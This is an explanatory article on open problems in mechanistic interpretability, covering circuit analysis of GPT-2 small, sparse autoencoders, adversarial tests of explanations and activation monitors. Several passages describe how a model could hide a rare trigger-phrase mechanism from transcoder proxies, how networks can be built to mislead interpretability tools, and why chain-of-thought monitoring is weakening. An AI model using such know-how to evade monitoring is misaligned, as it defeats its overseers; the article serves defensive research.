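# Open problems in mechanistic interpretability and the shortage of adversarial tests of its claims

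## What an interpretability claim says and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs, by finding the network's working parts and describing what each one does. Engineers write the program that trains a network, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network behaves. Nobody writes down what those numbers mean, so researchers have to work it out afterwards.

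*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. Most published explanations rest on the weaker evidence of good average performance on a convenient set of inputs, and few people have tried hard to make one fail.

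### Inside a small language model

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the predicted probability that it comes next.

Researchers often study GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, because it is tiny by present standards. Given "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", it will usually continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the giver's name 99.3% of the time. The difference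 between the two logits averaged 3.56, and most results on this task use this logit difference as their score.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small is about 80% accurate on the same task. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, which measures how often the model scores the right name above the other name. The 80% figure presumably requires the right name to score above every other token as well.

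Inside the model, each token starts out as a list of 768 numbers. The lists then pass through 12 layers, and each layer reads them and adds something to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In symbols, if h₅ is the stream after layer 5, then

h₅ = h₄ + (what layer 5's attention adds) + (what layer 5's MLP adds).

A model's activations are the numbers at its internal points while it processes an input. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into logits.

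The attention part of a layer consists of attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small and 144 in all. Heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head divides a total weight of one among that position and the earlier ones, then copies in a mixture of their information in those proportions. When most of the weight falls on one token, researchers say that the head attends to that token. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles each position separately. It multiplies the list by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the layer's neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes information and MLPs transform it and retrieve facts. Since every component adds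 to the same stream, a researcher can split the final sum into each component's contribution.

### Features and the tools that look for them

A feature is a property of the input that a researcher claims a network represents internally, such as "this text is French". A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it harder to match features to neurons. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a network represents more features than it has numbers to hold them in, by giving each feature a direction (a particular pattern across those numbers) and letting the directions overlap a little. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis, and that neurons with mixed responses can arise without superposition.

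A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that researchers train to find such directions. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here h is an activation from the model under study, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The encoder produces z, a list much longer than h, and the decoder uses z to produce ĥ, an attempt to rebuild h. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to make the following quantity small:

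‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. For GPT-2 small's residual stream, an SAE eight times as wide as its input would have 6,144 entries in z, of which perhaps a few dozen would be active on any one token.

Each entry of z is a latent. Training does not reveal what a latent stands for, so a person or a language model reads the texts on which it is most active and writes a label for it. It therefore helps to distinguish "latent" from "feature", as Sharkey and colleagues do. A latent is a unit of the SAE, while researchers use "feature" for several different ideas about the network itself.

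A transcoder uses the same equations as an SAE but has a different training target. Researchers train it to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE describes only the activations at one point in the model.

### The circuit for indirect objects

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. Researchers look for circuits by interfering with the network. Ablation replaces a component's activation with something uninformative, which may be zero, the component's average, or its value on some other input (resample ablation). Patching copies an activation from one run into another. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" and replacing an activation with the one from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer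 moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation carried information about the country. The experiment does not test whether the activation also carried information common to both prompts, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

For every IOI sentence, Wang and colleagues made a companion with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the answer. Starting at the output, they replaced each head's activation with its activation on the companion sentence, only along the direct path from that head to the logits, and noted which replacements changed the logit difference. They then looked for earlier heads that fed the ones they had found, and repeated this step back through the model. They ended with 26 heads in seven groups.

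The proposed algorithm has three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and encode the repetition and its position. Induction heads, with input from previous-token heads, provide the same information through a different mechanism. At the end of the sentence, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to reduce the attention that the three name-mover heads give to "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two negative name movers push against the correct answer, possibly making the model less confident when it is wrong. Eight backup name movers contribute little unless someone ablates the name movers, in which case they take over the copying.

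Some of the evidence for these roles is strong. Wang and colleagues calculated what a name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also patched the S-inhibition heads with activations from sentences in which both the identity and the position of the repeated name pointed to the other person. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so "John" now led "Mary" by almost as much as it had trailed before.

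### Three kinds of claim

Researchers make at least three quite different kinds of claim with these tools, and different evidence counts against each.

If a latent means "French text", it should be active on French and inactive on everything else. If the claim is also that the network uses this information, then turning the latent up or down should change how the network handles French. Barez and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of a feature, which has to be predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. A French letter that doesn't activate the latent is evidence against the label, and so is a Portuguese recipe that does, or an intervention on the latent that doesn't change how the model handles French. One such case is enough to refute a label that is meant to hold without exception. Most labels are claims about most cases, so someone has to specify how many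 exceptions would refute them.

The claim that a circuit performs a task has more parts. For IOI, it implies that the 26 heads alone give the network's answers, that the other 118 heads are dispensable for this task, and that each group of heads does what its name suggests. An IOI sentence on which the circuit and the full network predict different names would refute the claim, as would a head outside the circuit whose removal changes the answer. If a different circuit did equally well, the claim could still be true, but the evidence would not single out this circuit. The claim covers only which attention heads matter on 15 sentence templates. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running in their experiments, and the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out every MLP after the first layer.

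An interpretability claim can also be that a network contains no dangerous mechanism, such as one for deceiving its users. Finding a single working example refutes this claim. Establishing it is much harder, because a failed search is strong evidence only if the search was likely to find the mechanism had it existed. Barez and colleagues count verifying a capability's absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, since behavioural tests can only confirm its presence. Claims of absence therefore get the least support from good average scores, although they matter most for safety.

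### The usual tests

In the standard test of a label, a person or language model sees the label but not the activations and predicts how active the latent will be on new texts. The tester then compares the predictions with the real values. This checks only the correlational half of the claim, and the result depends on which texts the tester samples.

For circuits, the standard test is ablation, and it comes in two forms. Barez and colleagues define them as ratios of averages over a set of inputs:

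necessity = 1 − (average score with the circuit ablated) ÷ (average score of the full network)

sufficiency = (average score with everything outside the circuit ablated) ÷ (average score of the full network)

On the IOI sentences, the circuit alone produced a logit difference within 0.46 of the full network's 3.56, a sufficiency of 87%. Necessity is harder to test because other heads can compensate for the ablated ones. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because backup heads took over their function, so the name movers would seem hardly to matter if judged by that drop alone. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns similar criteria (the circuit preserves the behaviour, the behaviour is localised, the circuit has no superfluous parts) into formal hypothesis tests and applies them to six circuits from the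 literature.

The scores also depend on what the tester puts in place of the missing activations. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a typical level that zero removes. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero and used averages over the three-name sentences instead. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues for resampling, which replaces an activation with one from another real input. Averages can also put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, whereas a resampled activation is still typical and loses only its connection to the right answer.

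Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram that matches parts of the network to steps of a simple algorithm. The procedure then swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that a swap should make no difference, and measures how much the network's performance drops. A drop means the explanation has left something out. For example, suppose a toy network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, part D checks whether either is true, and part C and the third number are irrelevant. The first number exceeds 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should be able to replace its activation on the other. C's activation can come from any input. The procedure makes all the permitted swaps together,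 working recursively from the output back to the input.

Redwood Research applied this test to its explanation of a small network that checks whether brackets balance. On the scale used, 100% is the intact network's performance and 0% is what remains after shuffling the correct answers. Two partial versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84%, while the full version, which made the most specific claims, recovered 72%. The team also tested the usual account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time. Researchers thought they understood these heads well, but a simple version of the account recovered only 35%, and it took several amendments to reach 86%. One of the project's researchers later commented that its core contribution was its negative results, and that these led the team to abandon interpretability within months.

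A good scrubbing score does not prove an explanation right either. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method cannot show which one the network uses. An explanation can also score better by omitting components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers. Redwood Research suggested adding an adversary who may make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most.

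Researchers can also test an explanation by building a replacement for part of the network or by using the explanation for an engineering task. Sharkey and colleagues describe how Cammarata and colleagues checked their account of curve-detecting neurons in an image network by replacing the learned parts with simple handmade ones. This is a severe test because whoever builds the replacement has to supply every detail. Engineering tasks include debugging a classifier or editing a model's behaviour. For these, Sharkey and colleagues set the highest standard as a fair comparison with rival methods on real tasks that were not chosen to favour the tool. Such comparisons are uncommon, and interpretability tools have not been consistently useful in them. An intervention can also work even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

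### Tests designed to make a claim fail

Nearly all these tests produce an average, which can hide large errors on individual prompts. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, a circuit for IOI goes badly wrong on one prompt in a hundred.

| Prompts | Share of prompts | Full network's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as % of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 3.60 | 3.50 | 97% |
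| Unusual | 1% | 3.60 | −2.00 | below zero (wrong name) |
| All | 100% | 3.60 | 3.45 | 96% |

With a score of 96%, this circuit would beat the published IOI circuit, but on the unusual prompts it picks the wrong name by a wide margin while the network picks the right one. A random test set of 100 prompts would contain none of these unusual prompts about 37% of the time. Errors can also cancel out, because Wang and colleagues' faithfulness measure compares the circuit's average with the network's average. A circuit that scored 2 points too high on half the prompts and 2 points too low on the rest would get a perfect score.

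In an adversarial test, the tester tries to make the claim fail by choosing an input, an ablation, a rival explanation or a model. The goal is to find the largest error within some permitted range, whereas an ordinary test estimates the mean error over a sample.

The most familiar kind of adversarial test uses a worst-case input. Wang and colleagues wrote passages in which both names occur twice, for instance by adding a short sentence about Mary's day between the trip to the shop and John's gift. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. In a control where the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%. But this was an attack on the model, and its success supports the explanation, which had given reason to expect it. An attack on the explanation would look for sentences on which the circuit and the network behave differently, and researchers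 have since run that kind of search on published circuits.

In a worst-case ablation, the tester picks the most damaging set of components to remove. If the IOI circuit is complete, deleting the same heads from the circuit and from the whole network should reduce performance equally in both. Wang and colleagues deleted ten random sets of heads, then whole groups, and found only small gaps between the circuit's performance and the network's. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap as much as possible. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The heads in these sets came from several groups, and Wang and colleagues usually couldn't interpret the sets clearly. The field's standard example of a successful circuit therefore failed a worst-case test in the paper that introduced it.

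The tester can also compare the circuit with a rival. Wang and colleagues compared theirs with a cruder circuit that had no backup heads or negative name movers. On faithfulness, the crude circuit came within 0.1 of the full network, closer than the published circuit's 0.46. Random deletions showed that the crude circuit was incomplete, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search. Another comparison is a null control, in which the tester applies the same method where there should be nothing to find, such as an untrained network, and checks whether the results are equally convincing. Some methods fail this test; Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which certain techniques for tracing an output back to the input gave results that did not depend on the model.

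Finally, the tester can build a model designed to mislead an interpretability method or hide a mechanism from it. Sharkey and colleagues cite networks that other researchers designed so that standard visualisations of their parts would be misleading. This kind of test most directly checks claims that a model lacks some mechanism, because if the tester has planted one and the method finds nothing, the tester knows the method missed it.

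Random noise is a much weaker test than any of these. A network can be disturbed in so many ways that a random disturbance will usually miss the few that matter, as the contrast between random and greedy deletions in GPT-2 small shows. In ordinary distribution shift, the inputs change for reasons unrelated to the claim, such as a move from news stories to emails, and the tester typically takes another average over the new inputs. An explanation could pass both tests and still fail when someone deliberately searches for cases that break it.

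A useful adversarial test needs a threat model, which states what the tester may change, what they know, and what counts as breaking the claim. A tester who may feed GPT-2 small any string of tokens will surely find gibberish on which the IOI circuit and the network disagree, but this proves little because the claim doesn't cover such inputs. For IOI, the threat model might allow any names and any grammatical English sentences with exactly one correct recipient, give the tester full knowledge of the 26 heads, and count the claim as broken whenever the circuit and the network rank the two names differently.

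## Open problems in taking a network apart and describing its parts

The review by Sharkey and colleagues, first released in January 2025 and published that September in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, divides reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. In practice, researchers move back and forth between these steps, because a description that fails validation may mean they split the network in the wrong places.

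### Where to cut

A network has obvious parts, such as neurons and attention heads, but many of these seem to do several jobs, and some jobs seem to involve many parts. For example, the three name-mover heads in the circuit for indirect objects all do much the same thing. The standard example of a neuron with several jobs is one in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) concluded from cases like this that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Superposition was the leading explanation and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the leading remedy, but SAEs have turned out to have serious problems too.

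An SAE never rebuilds an activation exactly, and a common way of reporting the error makes it look small. Researchers put the rebuilt activation ĥ into the model in place of the original h and see how much the model's loss rises. (The loss is the average penalty for giving the true next token a low probability.) They then calculate

loss recovered = (loss with h set to zero − loss with ĥ) ÷ (loss with h set to zero − original loss)

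Setting h to zero greatly increases the loss, so the denominator is large and even a mediocre SAE gets a high score. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, zeroing h raises it to 12, and the SAE raises it to 3.37. The SAE has then recovered 96% of the loss. But if loss falls in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.05, the model would have reached a loss of 3.37 with a tenth of the compute.

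These numbers are invented, but the effect is real. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This estimate is for one SAE at one layer, and studying a circuit requires several. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind broadly agreed in a reply, but pointed out that the right scaling curve is hard to find, which makes the conversion into compute uncertain.

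Even with better reconstruction, the pressure towards sparsity can produce the wrong parts. In feature splitting, a latent in a small dictionary splits into several in a larger one. A small SAE might have one latent for punctuation, a larger one might have separate latents for commas and question marks, and an even larger one might have a latent for commas in lists of cities. Nothing in the method indicates which dictionary matches the units the network uses.

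Feature absorption is more troublesome because it creates exceptions to a label that otherwise looks right. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" by orthogonal unit directions s and n, so that its activation on the word "snake" is s + n. An SAE with one latent for each direction reconstructs this with both latents at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A different SAE could have a snake latent with decoder direction (s + n)/√2, which reconstructs the activation by itself at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. The "starts with S" latent then has to be inactive on "snake", although it is active on other S words. Its label would probably still pass a test on a random sample of S words.

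Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn partly different latents if they start from different seeds, the settings that determine the random numbers used at the start of training. If a latent appears in one run but not the other, it is hard to say that it describes the model rather than the run. A more charitable reading is that a network represents far more features than any one dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different sample of real ones. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed seed instability among the failure modes of SAEs, along with splitting, absorption, duplicate latents and latents that never become active.

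The lack of an agreed theory of what a feature is makes all this harder to judge. SAEs assume that each feature is a direction, and that a stronger feature is a longer vector in that direction. Some things that networks represent don't fit this assumption well. Researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside language models, and an SAE would presumably split the circle into separate latents without showing that they belong together. Sharkey and colleagues count this kind of unexplained geometry among the open problems. They also object that SAEs decompose activations, whereas the mechanisms researchers want to explain are in the weights. Some newer methods decompose the weights directly.

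### Whether neurons were readable all along

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that most of this effort had been unnecessary because neurons were understandable to begin with. Earlier evidence, which Cammarata had helped to produce, suggested that most were not. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

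Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles." The new estimate, from preliminary audits of the open-weight language model Qwen3-32B, is that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1. When the team first studied this network, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata has now retrained it with ordinary later improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easily interpretable. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. If superposition were the explanation, the small versions should have packed unrelated things into the same neurons for lack of room. Instead, their neurons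 represented broader concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a large version had several for particular kinds of car. This experiment tests two explanations against each other, and the result counts against superposition, although it depends on judgements of what counts as interpretable.

The case is less clear for language models. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed responses to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history is plausible, but once such chains are allowed, a determined reader could probably connect almost any two things, so researchers need to specify in advance which pairs would count as unrelated. Cammarata accepts that the percentage depends on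 how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

A companion study reports firmer measurements. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a component called the router selects a few of them for each token. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways:

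- A judge model with the description could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text.
- For strong activations, simulating the neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.
- The descriptions were good enough to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

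The simulation result is the most impressive of these, because it tests what the neuron does as well as when it fires. The 95% is easier to achieve than it sounds, because almost any description of a Colorado neuron will separate passages about Colorado from random text. A harder test would use passages about Utah or skiing. The study's appendix describes a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

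Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons output rather than what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changes to many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. The 1% covers only what a neuron contributes on a single occasion, so it is not comparable with Cammarata's 90%. A neuron that added one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative could still do well on it.

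The main argument for SAEs was their sparsity, and it had already weakened before the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs.

The most direct challenge so far concerns scale. Under the pseudonym inneratom-ai, the researchers behind *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) took the same 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed budget and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number it needed went up about twentyfold. The number rose in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models:

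| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These figures don't contradict the claim that each neuron is readable, but they make a full account of one prediction look very long. They probably overstate the work needed to explain a specific behaviour, since many of the 286,000 neurons will have nothing to do with it. inneratom-ai also found that the expert model in the Goodfire study is less sparse than the headline figure suggests, because Tigges and colleagues left intact one expert that is always on. Counting that expert raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% when ranking all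 the neurons together.

A rise of 2.9% may not be small, either. On the invented scaling curve used above for SAEs, it would be like losing a bit over 40% of the training compute. It is also an average, so the 92.2% of activations that hardly matter on typical text could matter a great deal on a few unusual tokens. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire by returning to the field's original purpose, which was to explain and anticipate surprising behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Typical text contains few such situations, so the choice of prompts is important.

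Other critics were blunter. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of explaining neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally. Hilton's figure can be reconciled with Cammarata's 90% because they measure different things. One could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still understand little about how a million of them combine to write a proof.

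On balance, the older view that neurons are hopeless to interpret looks wrong, at least for the strong activations of MLP neurons in the models checked so far. It is less clear whether the 90% figure is right, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it. For claims that a model lacks some dangerous mechanism, the unexplained neurons matter most. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, so if 2–4% of them were still unexplained, there would be tens of thousands left to check.

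Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from full decomposition. Google DeepMind's team now tries to solve specific safety problems directly (Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic's team has made a similar move over the past year, mainly because the company needs help now with monitoring its models and investigating their misbehaviour (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

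### What a part responds to and what it does

Once researchers have isolated a part of a network, they can describe what activates it or what it does to the rest of the network. Sharkey and colleagues treat these as separate questions, and the answers can look quite different. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it adds the token "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention John.

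Labelling a part from the texts on which it is most active takes little effort and is often suggestive. But this method samples only the highest activations, and the pattern a reader picks out may be one of several that fit, so the labels can be convincing but wrong. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%, which partly supports the practice. Even strong activations can mislead if the labelling tool covers the wrong part of the text. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have several unrelated functions. It often fired because "boat" was the next word, but the labelling tool covered only the text before.

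Attribution methods try to be more precise by calculating how much each part of the input contributed to an activation. Many use the gradient, which is the rate at which the activation a changes as one input xᵢ changes:

contribution of xᵢ ≈ xᵢ × ∂a/∂xᵢ

Using gradients to attribute a latent's activation to its inputs is reliable only if the activation changes at a steady rate. Consider a latent that is active when a text contains "doctor" or "nurse", so that a = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where each x is 1 if its word is present and 0 otherwise. If both words are present, x₁ + x₂ is 2, and a small change to either input leaves a at 1. Both gradients are zero, so the method attributes the activation to neither word, although the latent would be inactive without them. Removing one word at a time fails too, because a stays at 1. The researcher has to remove both together, and with hundreds of words there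 are far too many combinations to try.

For effects, one popular tool is the logit lens. It takes the residual stream after some middle layer and converts it into logits as though the model ended there. With W as the matrix that the model uses for this conversion at the end, and leaving out a rescaling step, the formula is

logits after layer k = W hₖ

The logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into next-token predictions, often shows a plausible answer forming from one layer to the next. It works because every layer adds to the same running total, but it can be unreliable in early layers, where the model may encode information differently. It also reveals only what already looks like a prediction of the next token. For example, it can miss the role of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which matter because they change where later heads attend. That effect need not raise or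 lower the logit for "John" at the layer where it begins. Barez and colleagues survey two successors, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, that adjust the conversion to each layer. Patching an activation and measuring the change in the final output does capture indirect effects, but it shows only the total effect on the chosen prompts.

Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, by starting with a concept and looking for where the network represents it. They usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier that they train on activations:

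probability that the text is French = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training sets the direction w and the offset b. If the probe is accurate on new texts, the activations contain information about whether the text is French. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 that catalogued information about grammar, meaning and sentence length in the layers of language models.

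A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Activations contain many traces of the input that later layers may never use. The probe may also have detected something correlated with the concept, such as recipe text when all the French examples are recipes. And a probe can be flexible enough to learn the task on its own. In GPT-2 small, each activation has 768 numbers, so a linear probe can in general separate any 769 examples perfectly, whatever their labels.

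Probing researchers have developed decent answers to these worries. In a control task, they give each word a random label, train the same kind of probe to predict it, and subtract that accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels, its success on the real task means little. In amnesic probing, they remove the information that the probe relies on and check whether the network's behaviour changes. This comes closer to testing whether the network uses the information, but the removal may damage other information that shares the same directions. Probes also find only what someone thought to look for. Finding unexpected mechanisms, a large part of the reason for doing this research, requires a decomposition that doesn't start from a list of concepts.

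### Explaining a substitute network

SAEs and transcoders have a further problem, which Barez and colleagues call proxy fidelity. To trace a circuit through MLP layers, researchers often replace each layer with a transcoder, whose units are sparse and labeled, and study the resulting network as a proxy for the original. Training makes the two networks' outputs similar, but networks can produce the same outputs by different algorithms. For example, one program might add two-digit numbers by carrying, and another might look up the answer in a table of all 10,000 pairs. Comparing their outputs on two-digit numbers would not distinguish them, yet a description of the table lookup would be false of the program that carries.

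The practical danger is that the model may contain a mechanism that the proxy lacks. Suppose a model behaves normally except when a secret phrase appears, and the phrase occurs once in ten million tokens of the text used to train the transcoders. Suppose also that the transcoders fail to learn it, and that the proxy's loss on that token is higher by 10, which is an enormous error. The average loss then rises by

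10 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.000001

A researcher could search every unit of the proxy, correctly conclude that it contains nothing suspicious, and still miss something suspicious in the model.

Researchers can partly fix this by tracking what the proxy leaves out. They calculate the difference between a layer's true output and the transcoder's version, then add it back as an error term so that the outputs match the original exactly on that input. But the error term has no description, so the explanation doesn't cover any mechanism that the transcoder missed. Researchers can measure how large the error term is for a given prompt, but they can't tell whether it is harmless, and they see it only on prompts that they have thought to run.

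This is probably the best argument for going back to neurons. They belong to the model itself, so there is no reconstruction error and no risk that a different seed would have given different ones. The advantage shrinks once researchers simplify the network to make it readable. A model without the weakest 92.2% of its expert activations is also a proxy, though a much closer one, and a mechanism that works through many weak activations could disappear from it. Neurons also cover only the MLPs, so attention heads still need their own decomposition.

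### Treating hypotheses as conclusions

The last of the three steps is validation, where Sharkey and colleagues criticise the field's habits as well as its tools. They write that researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. For example, a researcher might look at twenty texts that strongly activate a latent, notice that they are all about legal disputes, and label the latent "legal disputes". The label fits those texts because the researcher derived it from them. It is still a guess, and it needs testing on other texts, including some chosen to prove it wrong.

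*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares the situation to a well-known false positive in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. The same problem can arise with a dictionary of latents. If someone tests 6,144 latents for a link with a concept, and each test has a 5% false positive rate, about 307 latents will pass even if none is related to the concept.

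Correcting for the number of tests is not difficult, but it solves only part of the problem. Méloux and colleagues cite work in which feature attribution, probing, SAEs and even causal analyses failed null controls, giving plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An untrained language model still gives each word its own list of numbers, so a latent that responds to "cat" in such a model may have an accurate label, but the label isn't evidence of anything the model learned. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is. They also warn that the data may sometimes fit several explanations equally well, in which case more data of the same kind won't help.

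All the other problems depend on this one, because solving any of them means choosing between rival accounts of the same network. Neurons and SAE latents are rival ways of dividing it into parts, and so are SAE dictionaries trained from two different seeds. To choose well, researchers need a test that distinguishes correct explanations from incorrect ones. They mostly have scores for reconstruction, sparsity and average prediction, and in the snake example, the SAE with a gap in its "starts with S" latent scored better.

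## Open problems in using interpretability for safety, science and policy

A correct account of a network should be useful, so usefulness is another way to choose between rival accounts. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the field hopes to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modify their mechanisms, predict what they will do in unfamiliar situations, improve their training, and extract knowledge that people lack. It has had some success, but unevenly, and simpler methods have sometimes done as well or better.

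### Monitoring a model while it runs

Developers can monitor a model by reading what it writes, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), but this only helps if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey gives two signs that this kind of monitoring is becoming less dependable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

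A monitor that reads activations doesn't depend on what the model writes, and it can take very little compute. A linear probe on one layer of GPT-2 small needs 768 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs over 100 million. An SAE with 6,144 latents needs about 4.7 million for its encoder alone.

Kramár and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind reported in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that SAE-based classifiers were worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful requests. The team had predicted the opposite, and there was a good argument that SAEs would be worth the extra effort. A probe can use any direction in the activations, including one that only happens to go with harmful requests in the training examples. A classifier built from a few readable latents should be less prone to such accidents, so it should work better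 on unfamiliar inputs. One plausible reason for the result is that an SAE discards whatever it fails to reconstruct, and some of that may be useful for the task.

The team cut back its SAE research as a result. Nanda and colleagues still consider SAEs powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of whether it knows facts about a person. They recommend building a dataset of examples instead when the target is already known.

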